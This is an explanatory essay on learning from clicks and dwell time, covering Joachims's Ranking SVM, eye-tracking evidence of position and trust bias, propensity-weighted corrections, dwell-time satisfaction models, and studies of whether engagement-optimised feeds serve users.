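# Learning from implicit feedback: clicks and dwell time as preference signals

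## How can a click be read as a preference?

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records in ordinary use, such as clicks or time spent, and that its designers read as evidence of what people prefer. Explicit feedback is a judgment that a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Search engines rely heavily on implicit feedback, as do recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products to show someone. They do so mostly because implicit feedback is more plentiful. Few people will stop to rate a search result, but every search leaves a log of what the user typed, what the engine showed and what the user clicked, and keeping that log costs almost nothing.

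People usually click to get something done, rarely to express an opinion, and they do so on a page that someone else has arranged. A designer who wants to learn from clicks therefore needs a rule for inferring preferences from them, and some reason to trust that rule.

Clicks still matter a great deal in search, and some of the evidence became public through an antitrust case, *United States v. Google*. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described Navboost, a Google system that aggregates data on queries and clicks, and noted that Google trains it on 13 months of user data, as much as Microsoft's Bing receives in over 17 years. The court ordered Google to share this kind of data with qualified competitors. In May 2026, the judge declined to pause the order because sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search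 monopoly suit* (2026). Both sides have appealed and asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Why a click is not a grade

In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims developed a way to train a search engine on clicks alone, or nearly alone. For each search, the clickthrough data contain a triplet (q, r, c): the query q, the ranking r that the engine showed, and the set c of results that the user clicked. To collect the data, Joachims routed every link on the results page through an intermediate server, which recorded the click and sent the user on to the page.

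Clicks depend on the ranking as well as on the query, so clicked results in such a log can't simply be treated as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. Users are less likely to click a result far down the list, however good it is. At rank 10,000, the chance is practically zero, even if that page is the best answer.

Joachims had data showing how misleading it can be to read clicks as grades. LASER, a search engine for Carnegie Mellon University's computer science pages, had tried out three ranking methods, and the comparison covered about 1,400 queries. People who looked at the three sets of rankings judged them substantially different in quality, yet the average rank of a click was nearly the same for each method (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, with margins of error of around one whole rank). If clicks were grades, users of a better method should have clicked nearer the top, because that is where it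 puts good pages. Joachims's explanation is that users scan only the first ten or so results and click whatever looks most promising there, even when the list is worse.

### From clicks to pairs

A click can still be read as a preference for one result over another. In the paper's example, a user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked results 1, 3 and 7. If the user read the list from the top down, they must have seen result 2 and passed it over before clicking result 3, which is some evidence that they thought result 3 was better. By the same reasoning, the click on result 7 suggests that the user preferred result 7 to results 2, 4, 5 and 6.

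The general rule is to treat a clicked result as better than every unclicked result above it. Each such comparison is a pairwise preference between two items for a given query. Any one of these preferences may be wrong, and Joachims claims only that they are right more often than chance.

The rule leaves out many possible comparisons. It yields no preference for result 1, since there was no result above it to skip. It yields none between results 3 and 7, since the user clicked both, and none involving results 8 to 10, which the user may never have looked at. Someone who clicks the top result and leaves contributes no training data, even if that result satisfied them.

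### The Ranking SVM

The next step is to learn a scoring function from these pairs. Joachims describes each combination of query q and document d by a list of numbers, the feature vector Φ(q, d). One feature might measure how well the query's words match the page's title, and another might be 1 if Google ranks the page in its top ten and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm assigns each feature a weight, and these weights form a vector w. The document's score is w·Φ(q, d), the weighted sum of its features, and the engine sorts documents by score.

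To say what counts as a good ranking, Joachims uses Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings. Count the pairs that both orderings put the same way round (P) and the pairs on which they disagree (Q). Then

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

The orderings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 disagree on three pairs out of ten, so τ is 0.4. For a fixed set of documents, maximizing τ is the same as minimizing Q, the number of pairs on which two orderings disagree. A click log contains only some of the pairs from the user's ideal ranking, so in practice the learner is trained to violate as few of those pairs as possible.

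Finding the weights that violate the fewest pairs is computationally intractable in general. Joachims borrows the standard way round this from the support vector machine (SVM), a method for separating two classes of things with as wide a gap between them as possible. The resulting method, the Ranking SVM, solves this problem:

minimise ½ w·w + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w·Φ(q, dᵢ) ≥ w·Φ(q, dⱼ) + 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every observed preference of dᵢ over dⱼ.

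The preferred document should outscore the other by at least 1. If it doesn't, ξᵢⱼ is the shortfall, and the objective adds a penalty of C for each unit of it. The term ½ w·w keeps the weights small. Without it, the learner could create a gap of 1 simply by multiplying every weight by a large number. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

Now move one term across the inequality:

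w·(Φ(q, dᵢ) − Φ(q, dⱼ)) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ.

This is the constraint of an ordinary classification SVM, applied to the difference between two feature vectors. Suppose result 3 has a title match of 0.9 and is outside Google's top ten, so its vector is (0.9, 0), while result 2 has the vector (0.4, 1). The difference is (0.5, −1). With weights (3, 1), the score difference is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so result 3 correctly ranks higher, but the difference is 0.5 short of the required gap of 1. Ranking becomes a yes-or-no classification of pairs, which existing software could handle. Reward models for language models also learn a score from pairs. Anything that depends only on the query cancels in the subtraction, which is appropriate because the user only compared results for the same query.

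### A ranking that satisfies every click

The rule produces a preference only when a user clicks a result below one they skipped, so every preference it extracts contradicts the order on the page. Reversing that order would satisfy all of them at once, a problem the 2002 paper does not spell out. In the example, the reversed list puts 7 above 6, 5, 4 and 2, and puts 3 above 2, as the extracted preferences require. A learner with no other information could therefore do very well on its training data by putting the search engine's lowest-ranked results at the top.

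For every document that a user clicked, Joachims also added 50 artificial constraints to the training set, each requiring the clicked document to outrank another picked at random from the candidates. No user expressed these preferences, but Joachims argues that they should hold in most cases for the best possible ranking, and that they stabilise the learning and keep the result "somewhat close to the original rankings".

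In the running example, three clicks yield five real preferences, and this seemingly sensible fix adds 150 artificial ones. Each query had a hundred or more candidates, and users mostly click near the top, so a typical artificial preference favors a page the engines ranked high over one they ranked low. The learned function broadly follows the existing rankings largely because of these artificial preferences, and the clicks then adjust it. Later researchers found statistical ways to correct for position directly.

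### Two experiments with Striver

To test the method, Joachims built a meta-search engine called Striver. It sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot, pooled the top 100 results from each and re-ranked them.

Given what had happened with LASER, Joachims needed a fair way to compare rankings, so he used an interleaved comparison, which merges two rankings, A and B, into a single list. At any depth in the list, the numbers of top results the user has seen from A and from B differ by at most one. The test is blind because all results look alike, so the user can't tell which ranking supplied which. Suppose a user clicks results 1, 3 and 7 of a merged list, and that by result 7 the list has covered the top four of both rankings. If three of A's top four got clicks and only one of B's did, that counts as a vote for A. A user's habit of clicking near the top no longer matters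 much, because it helps A and B about equally. The inference still assumes that users click somewhat more often on more relevant links and that nothing else about the presentation favours one side.

For the offline experiment, Joachims used Striver for all his own searches during October 2001, with results from Google and MSNSearch interleaved. This gave 112 queries with at least one click. Trained on part of this data and tested on the rest, the Ranking SVM reached an error of about 10% on the held-out preferences. Google's and MSNSearch's own rankings violated substantially more of these preferences.

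The comparison with the two engines is less impressive than it sounds. In an interleaved list, one page can appear below another only if at least one of the two source rankings did not place it higher. Every preference extracted from a click therefore contradicts Google, MSNSearch or both, and on those preferences alone the two error rates would have to add up to at least 100%. Both are far lower in Joachims's graph, so the held-out set almost certainly included the artificial constraints, which always outnumber the real ones. The 10% mostly measures how well the learned function separates clicked pages from random pages, which is easier than predicting which of two neighbouring results a user would choose.

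The online experiment is better evidence. From 31 October 2001, about 20 researchers and students in the artificial intelligence unit at the University of Dortmund used Striver as their ordinary search engine. By 20 November they had supplied 260 training queries. Joachims trained the Ranking SVM on these and, until 2 December, interleaved the learned ranking with one of three rivals chosen at random. Users clicked more results from the learned ranking than from Google on 29 of 88 queries and fewer on 13. On the other 46 they clicked equally many from each, or nothing. The learned ranking won 18 of 40 queries against MSNSearch and lost 4. It won 21 of 52 and lost 9 against a simple merger that listed every engine's first choice, then every engine's second choice, and so on. All three differences were statistically significant. The win over the simple merger matters most because it suggests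 that the learned ranking did not succeed merely by pooling results from Google and four other engines.

However, the experiment covered only one laboratory for about a month. The statistical test treats each query as separate evidence, though a few heavy users among the 20 or so participants could have supplied many of the queries. The group was also very uniform. The features with the largest learned weights included a bonus for pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, and another for German sites, which suit German computer scientists but few other people. Joachims presents this specialization as an advantage, since a search engine could adapt to a small group without manual tuning. He concludes only that the learned ranking beat Google's "for this group of users", and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for the general public.

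### Watching users' eyes

Everything so far assumes that, before they click, people read down the results, notice the ones they skip, and reject them. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) checked this with an eye tracker in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They gave students at Cornell University ten questions to answer with Google. For five, the students had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and for the other five, a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic.

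The study had two phases. In the first, students saw Google's ordinary results, and 29 of them provided usable eye-tracking data. The second phase had three conditions and 16 students with usable data. Six of these saw the normal ranking, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page of results in reverse order. Nobody suspected any tampering. Separate judges, working from a shuffled list, ranked the abstracts (the title, snippet and address shown for each result) by how promising they looked.

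On average, people read from the top down, but less thoroughly than the rule requires. Students had looked at the second result 83% of the time before clicking the third, but at the fourth only 45% of the time before clicking the sixth. The true figures are probably higher, because the tracker missed some glances, sometimes even at the result the student clicked. Even so, students never saw a fair number of the "skipped" results.

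The top two results offered a cleaner test, because students looked at both about equally often. Any difference in clicks between them can't be put down to one being out of sight. These are the cases from the second phase in which a student clicked exactly one of the two:

| Ranking shown | Result the judges thought more relevant | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
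| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Neither | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 |

Under the normal ranking, the more relevant result took 19 of 20 clicks when Google listed it first and 2 of 7 when Google listed it second. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias. Users click the top result partly because they trust the engine to have put the best one there. Trust bias is one part of position bias, the effect of an item's place on the page on its chance of a click, whatever its relevance. Seven cases are very few, and the better result may be better by a wider margin when Google lists it first. The swapped ranking was meant to address that possibility, and there too the first result drew more clicks even when the second was more relevant, by 10 to 7. Perhaps the strongest evidence is that when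 the judges saw no difference between the two results, students picked the first in 20 cases out of 24.

The reversed ranking revealed a second distortion, quality bias, meaning that what people click depends on how good the other results are. Students who saw the reversed ranking scanned more of the page, clicked further down, and clicked on worse results. Among clicks in the top five positions, the clicked abstracts had an average rank of 2.67 in the judges' order (where 1 is best) for the normal and swapped rankings, and 3.27 for the reversed one. This controlled experiment shows the same problem as the LASER puzzle.

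The 2002 rule still did rather well. In the first phase, the preferences it extracted from clicks agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and two human judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, which is about the most one could hope for from the rule. In the second phase, agreement was 88.0% on normal rankings, 79.6% on swapped ones and 83.0% on reversed ones, differences small enough to be due to chance.

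The rule holds up because it yields a preference only when a user has overridden the engine's ranking. Trust bias pushes users toward higher results, so a user who clicks lower down anyway probably has a reason. When a user wrongly trusts the engine and clicks a first result that is worse than the second, the rule usually yields no preference rather than a wrong one. Joachims and colleagues also tried a rule that follows the engine's order, in which a clicked result is preferred to the unclicked one just below it. This rule scored higher in the first phase, at 84.1%, but it would have scored 62.4% even if users had blindly clicked the top result every time, and its score fell to 70.0% on reversed rankings.

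Even if eight in ten of the extracted preferences are correct, the problem of reversal remains. Every one of them contradicts the order shown, because the many cases in which users agreed with the engine never enter the training data.

Users click on a result after reading its abstract, before they have seen the page itself. When the judges in the second phase rated the pages, the rule agreed with them 78.2% of the time, compared with 83.1% for abstracts. The difference could be due to chance, but lower agreement for pages is plausible because an abstract can make a page seem better than it is. Users who discover this go back and try another result. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google collects data on whether they do so and how quickly.

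## How are the distortions in clicks and dwell time corrected?

Joachims's 2002 rule uses only clicks on results ranked below one the user skipped. Later researchers kept every click and estimated how likely the user was to have looked at that position on the page.

### Counting the users who never looked

They started from the examination model. A user clicks a result if they look at it and then find it appealing, so

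P(click) = P(the user looks) × P(the user clicks, having looked).

In the simplest version, the first probability depends only on the result's rank, and the second only on the query and the result.

In an invented example, every user looks at rank 1 and a quarter of users look at rank 4. In 100 searches, the result at rank 1 gets 30 clicks and the result at rank 4 gets 15. The top result gets twice as many clicks, but only about 25 users saw the lower one. Dividing each click rate by the probability that a user looks at that rank gives 30% for the top result and 60% for the lower one, so the engine has ranked them in the wrong order.

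Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, base a training method on this division. They call the chance that a user looks at a result its propensity, p, and count each click 1/p times. This technique comes from causal inference and is called inverse propensity weighting. In the example, a click at rank 4 counts as four clicks, because for every user who saw the result and liked it, about three others would have liked it but never looked.

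To see why this works, suppose we score a ranking by adding up the ranks of its relevant results, so that a lower total is better. A relevant result that a new ranking puts at rank k should add k to the total. The log contains a click on that result only if the user looked at it, which happens with probability p, and in that case it adds k/p. On average it adds p × k/p = k, as it should. This holds for any new ranking, as long as every relevant result had some chance of being seen. Results without clicks add nothing, so we don't have to decide whether the user rejected them or never saw them.

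The method also tolerates some mistaken clicks. Suppose users who look at an irrelevant result still click it 10% of the time. Those clicks inflate the total by the same amount for every ranking, because the ranks of all the results always add up to the same number. The best ranking therefore stays the best, as long as users click relevant results more often than irrelevant ones. Trust bias undermines this argument because it makes a mistaken click more likely at the top of the page than further down.

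A small change to the Ranking SVM trains it to score each clicked result above every other candidate for that query, including those ranked below it, and multiplies the penalty for falling short by 1/p. A click on the top result now counts as evidence, and reversing the list no longer satisfies all the training data.

### Finding out where people look

Click logs don't record where people looked, so Joachims and colleagues estimated it with an experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with the one at a randomly chosen rank between 1 and 21. Moving a result doesn't change its content, so if users click it 40% of the time at rank 1 and 10% of the time at rank 4, for example, rank 4 must get a quarter as many looks. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every click's weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes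 out best. The lowest viewing chance they estimated was about 0.12 times that of rank 1.

They then trained the weighted Ranking SVM on 21 days of clicks and interleaved its results with those of an unweighted version. The weighted version won 95 queries, lost 60 and tied 102. It won 87, lost 48 and tied 83 against the engine's hand-tuned ranking. Both differences were statistically significant.

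This is good evidence for the method, especially since the estimates were rough. Joachims and colleagues blended the swap data with the overall click rate at each rank, which falls partly because lower-ranked results are worse. The blend therefore probably underestimated the chance that users viewed low-ranked results. In their simulations, such underestimates were harmful, while overestimating small chances did little damage.

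Swapping results means that some users find the best result in the wrong place. But if results never move, the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of appeal using a log. The 15% click rate at rank 4 could mean that 25% of users see the result and 60% of those like it, or that 50% see it and 30% of those like it. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows when the log is enough for a common industrial version of the model, in which one neural network estimates relevance and another estimates the effect of position. The ranks only need to be linked by results that appear at more than one of them. For instance, one result might appear at ranks 1 and 2, and another at 2 and 3. Without such links, similar results can appear at different ranks instead, if the model learns from features that they share.

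A strong existing ranking can still distort training. If the engine ranks partly by a business rule that the new model has no data on, the model's errors correlate with position, and training attributes to the top positions some of the appeal of the results shown there. In simulations by Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, less random rankings made this error worse, but did no harm when the model could represent users' behaviour exactly.

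### When users don't behave like the model

Weighting works very well in simulation. Joachims and colleagues generated clicks from a set of expert-rated search results, with a third of the clicks on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted method approached the score of a model trained on all the expert ratings. The unweighted method barely improved, because more data reduces random error but not bias. The unweighted method did better only when clicks were scarce, because a few very heavily weighted clicks can then outweigh all the others. The usual remedy is to cap the weights.

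However, these simulated users behaved as the examination model assumes, so they were just as likely to look at rank 4 when the top result had answered their question as when it was useless. But the eye-tracking study had already found that students scanned further down the page when the results were bad.

The main alternative is the cascade model, which Craswell and colleagues described in 2008 in a comparison of click models. It assumes that users read from the top, click the first relevant result and stop, so they never see the results below it. This is realistic for many searches, but the model allows only one click per page, so it doesn't fit a user who clicks results 1, 3 and 7. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) describe several later compromises in *CLAX*, a software library for click models. In the user browsing model, the chance that a user looks at a result depends on its rank and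 the position of the last click. The dynamic Bayesian network model separates the appeal of a snippet from the user's satisfaction with the page behind it, and users may continue down the list if the page disappoints them.

Logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu allowed a large test on real data. They cover 1.2 billion searches and were released with expert ratings for about 397,000 pairs of queries and pages. The team that released them found no clear benefit from four correction methods, but their models scored below a random ordering of the pages, so something else was probably wrong. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, training on a cleaned sample of about 1.8 million searches.

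The table gives scores for models that used the new team's own text representations. The measure, DCG@10, adds up the expert ratings of the top ten results, giving more weight to those ranked higher.

| How the model learns from clicks | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.546 | 7.436 | 7.657 |
| Whole list at once | 7.844 | 7.885 | 7.890 |
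| Pairs, weighted by their effect on the ranking | 8.233 | not tested | 8.216 |

Correction changed the score by around 1% in either direction, while the choice of learning objective changed it by as much as 9%. When Hager and colleagues trained whole language models on the clicks instead of small rankers, the best uncorrected model scored 8.478 and its weighted counterpart scored only 7.450. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that counts the words a query and a page share and gives more weight to rare words, scored 9.544, higher than every model trained on clicks.

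Position bias was present in these logs, and four ways of estimating it gave roughly similar results. Each correction method that predicts clicks predicted them better than its uncorrected counterpart, but the corrections didn't produce rankings that the experts preferred. Hager and colleagues suggest several reasons, including more complex user behaviour, an engine that already ranks well, and experts who disagree with users about what is relevant.

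The choice of test pages may explain part of BM25's win. The models trained on pages that Baidu had placed in its top ten, so they had little chance to learn to reject bad pages, but the experts also rated pages from the top 1,000 candidates. Hager and colleagues also stress that their results apply only to this dataset, and the earlier live test, which the weighted method won, is still evidence for that method.

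More recently, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* that about two-thirds of Baidu searches with any click had exactly one, and only 1.2% had more than two. People stop clicking once they have found an answer, so many of the results they see but don't click are good. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second weight, which reduces the influence of searches where users probably left good results unclicked.

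The second weight is estimated from where the clicks fall. A lone click at rank 4 was more informative than one at rank 2 or 3, perhaps because three results fit on a phone screen and a user who scrolls past them has probably rejected them. On nDCG@10, a version of the same measure on which a perfect ranking scores 1, the uncorrected model scored 0.4948, position weighting alone scored 0.4925, and the combined method scored 0.5020. The combined method's 1.5% gain over the uncorrected model is statistically significant but small.

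Another option is to get some training labels from a source other than clicks. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025), Yu, Bi and colleagues had a language model grade about 2.6 million query-page pairs, then compared rankers trained on those grades with rankers trained on corrected clicks. On Baidu's data, the click-trained rankers did slightly better on frequent queries (0.627 against 0.620) and clearly worse on rare ones (0.571 against 0.621). Their explanation for the frequent queries is that nearly every result is on topic, so clicks carry information about authority and quality that a language model has trouble judging from the text. Adding pages that people had judged irrelevant to the training data improved the click-trained rankers, which supports the idea that a shortage of irrelevant examples was part of the problem at Baidu.

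### How long is long enough?

Even after correction for position, clicks can mislead because people click before they have seen the page. Designers turned to dwell time, the time a user spends on an item after opening it, to filter out mistaken clicks and clicks on misleading headlines. In search, the most popular filter is the 30-second rule, which Fox and colleagues proposed in 2005. It counts a click as a sign that the user was satisfied if they stay for at least 30 seconds.

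*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) presented evidence from Microsoft against using any single dwell-time threshold. For example, the 30-second rule would wrongly count a click as satisfied when someone searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a difficult page that didn't help them. It would also miss a satisfied click from someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm and spent only 19 seconds on an easy page.

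Kim and colleagues wanted to see how the right dwell-time threshold varies, which required far more clicks than human judges could label. They instead took 91,000 clicks and assumed that users were dissatisfied if they then reworded their query, and satisfied otherwise. For each type of page, they fitted one curve to the dwell times of satisfied users and another to those of dissatisfied users, then found the dwell time at which satisfaction became more likely than dissatisfaction. This was about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderately difficult ones and over 200 for the hardest.

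These cut-offs are much longer than 30 seconds, but they can't simply replace it. Kim and colleagues balanced the data so that half the clicks were satisfied. In a random sample of ordinary searches, judges rated 82.8% of clicks as satisfied, so satisfaction would be more likely than dissatisfaction even after a considerably shorter stay. A cut-off of 160 seconds would also still misclassify the person looking for a side dish. The more useful finding is that the meaning of a given dwell time depends on the page.

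Kim and colleagues then tried to predict judges' verdicts on 3,204 clicks, half of them satisfied, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Dwell time, plus features from the fitted curves | 70.0% |
| Query and page characteristics, without dwell time | 73.7% |
| Query and page characteristics, plus dwell time | 74.2% |
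| All of these together | 80.7% |

Raw dwell time does little better than chance by itself, and adding it to what was already known about the query and page made no significant difference. Comparing it with the fitted curves helped much more. Some of that gain may not come from dwell time, however, because the curves for a new page depend on details such as its length and layout, which the simpler models did not have. The judges were also outsiders who inferred satisfaction from the search log and the page, so even the best figure measures agreement with their informed guesses.

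### Making times comparable

The Microsoft team measured dwell time as the gap between a click and the user's next click or query, which includes any time spent in another browser tab. *Beyond Clicks*, a 2014 Yahoo paper by Yi, Hong and colleagues, described a system for recommended content that uses a script in the page to count time only while the page is in focus. If someone reads for 40 seconds, spends five minutes in another tab and returns for 20 seconds, this system records a dwell time of one minute, while the Microsoft method could record six.

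Yahoo also had to compare articles with videos, and phones with desktop computers. Dwell times are very uneven, with a few extremely long visits, so the system works with their logarithms. For each content type and device, it takes the average μ and standard deviation σ of the logged times and converts a visit of t seconds into

z = (ln t − μ) / σ.

The score z measures how unusual the visit was for that kind of item, and the system can convert it back into the equivalent time on an article.

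Suppose a typical visit lasts 60 seconds for an article on a desktop, 30 seconds for an article on a phone, and 120 seconds for a video, and that one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling in each case. A 240-second visit to a video and a 60-second visit to an article on a phone are then both one standard deviation above the norm, so each counts the same as 120 seconds on a desktop article.

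Yahoo tested these times as weights in training, so that a click followed by a long visit counted for more. Mean average precision, which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list, rose from 0.4111 with plain clicks to 0.4232, an improvement of about 3%. Yahoo also ran a live test in the summer of 2013, but judged it by a proprietary measure of engagement. Outsiders can't check whether that measure rises with time spent, which would give an advantage to a system trained on time.

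Video needs a further correction, because people can watch a long video for longer. Ranking by predicted watch time alone would favour ten-minute videos over 30-second clips, even if viewers abandoned most of the long ones early. In 2022, Zhan, Pei and colleagues, working with the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, proposed grouping videos of similar length and predicting how a viewer's watch time will rank within the group. Watching 28 seconds of a 30-second clip might be longer than 80% of the watch times for clips of that length, while watching one minute of a ten-minute video might be longer than only 30% for its group. The clip would then score higher, although the viewer spent less than half as long on it.

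Adjusting for difficulty makes the comparison fairer by accounting for how long people usually spend on similar pages, but it still relies on time, which can't show whether a particular reader was satisfied. Someone can spend longer than usual on a page because it is absorbing or because the answer is buried at the bottom, and both visits get the same z. On the hardest pages in the Microsoft data, the most common length for a dissatisfied visit was over 50 seconds.

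## Does maximising clicks and time spent serve users?

In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by number of views and began ranking them by watch time, which is dwell time for video. The old system rewarded whatever got people to click, including what YouTube (2012) called "cleavage thumbnails", even if viewers left a few seconds later. YouTube changed its suggested videos first, in March, and later extended the change to search. The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, counting time spent on whatever the viewer watched next as well as on the suggested video.

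YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and added that more watching also brings in more revenue. The change seems to have fixed the problem it was meant to fix. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports YouTube figures in which clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. The inference that people who watch more are happier is less secure, because it relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want.

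### Two selves, one feed

Suppose a party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of online feeds around this example.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows how such visits tend to go. The model describes a feed with three numbers:

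- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If the user's time is worth 1 per item elsewhere, the expected length of a visit, in items, is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

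and its expected net value to the reflective self is

S = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items that the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the items the user watches after the reflective self has had enough. Each of these later items makes the visit one item longer and wastes one item's worth of time. The user stays away if S would be negative.

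Here are four invented feeds:

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Moreish | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Very moreish | 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 (a visit would last 29) | 0 (a visit would be worth −9) |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 21 | 3 |

A visit lasts 11 items on the ordinary feed and 19 on the moreish one, so a platform that compared them by visit length would choose the moreish feed, although users get a ninth as much value from it as from the ordinary feed. If the platform then made the feed slightly more moreish, users would quit. When a platform can change only moreishness, time spent is always highest at the setting where a visit is worth nothing to the user.

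The padded feed fails for a different reason. It is no harder to stop watching than the ordinary one, but it takes twice as long to satisfy the reflective self and gives it less per item. An example is a series of instructional videos that could have been one short video.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed that maximises time is not the one users value most, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. Time spent is therefore a good guide when nothing in the feed is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.1, v always lies within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed holds people for ten items. The feed that maximises time then gives the user at most about 1.2 units less value than the best feed, out of roughly 10.

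The platform in this model already wants its users to be happy, but it observes only how long they stay, so a change of motive would not solve the problem. It could learn more from return visits, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But return visits are a weak test, since users keep returning to the moreish feed as long as a visit is worth anything at all to them.

The model shows that time spent and value can diverge, but not that they do on any real platform. It also assumes that the reflective self is always right. Someone who meant to watch one video and watched ten may have found them better than expected.

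### Asking people about their own feeds

One way to look for a divergence is to ask people whether they want what the algorithm picks for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

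The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings usually vary.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
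| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| The reader's own feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but they wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, but it made them happier and angrier.

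People's behaviour favours the algorithm much more clearly. Cunningham and colleagues report that some users, whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline since 2016, saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. So a large difference in use went with a tiny difference in what people said they wanted. The extra use may not have been unwanted, because slightly better tweets could be enough to keep someone scrolling. That explanation works less well for political tweets, because the algorithm picked ones that people wanted less.

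Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. From each person's roughly 20 tweets, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This reduced anger and raised happiness. It also reduced hostility, but almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may sincerely want a one-sided feed, so serving stated preferences would not necessarily be good for politics.

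The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. Because the audit captured only a moment, it can't show whether the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed or what those accounts posted.

### Taking Facebook away, and then only its ranking

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, measured well-being directly in a randomised experiment that had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

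After the break, people would accept 14% less money to stay off Facebook, according to *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* in Chicago Policy Review. This suggests that they had overvalued Facebook while using it, though they still put a high price on it afterwards. In an earlier version of their paper, Allcott and colleagues judged that any such bias was probably minor compared with the large benefit users got from Facebook. In the published abstract, they emphasise the bias more and conclude that traditional measures may overstate the benefit.

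The deactivation experiment measured the effects of using Facebook, so it can't isolate the effects of how the feed is ranked. Deactivation removed friends' posts, groups and news all at once, and leaving a purely chronological Facebook might have had the same effects. To test the ranking, researchers have to change only the order of the posts.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run during the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited around 40,000 volunteers, according to ABS-CBN News, and gave some of them chronological feeds on Facebook or Instagram for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Yet political polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

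The chronological feed wasn't clearly better, either. On Facebook it contained less uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%, and on Instagram that share rose by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ordinary feed ranks by quality as well as by predicted engagement. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of maximising engagement.

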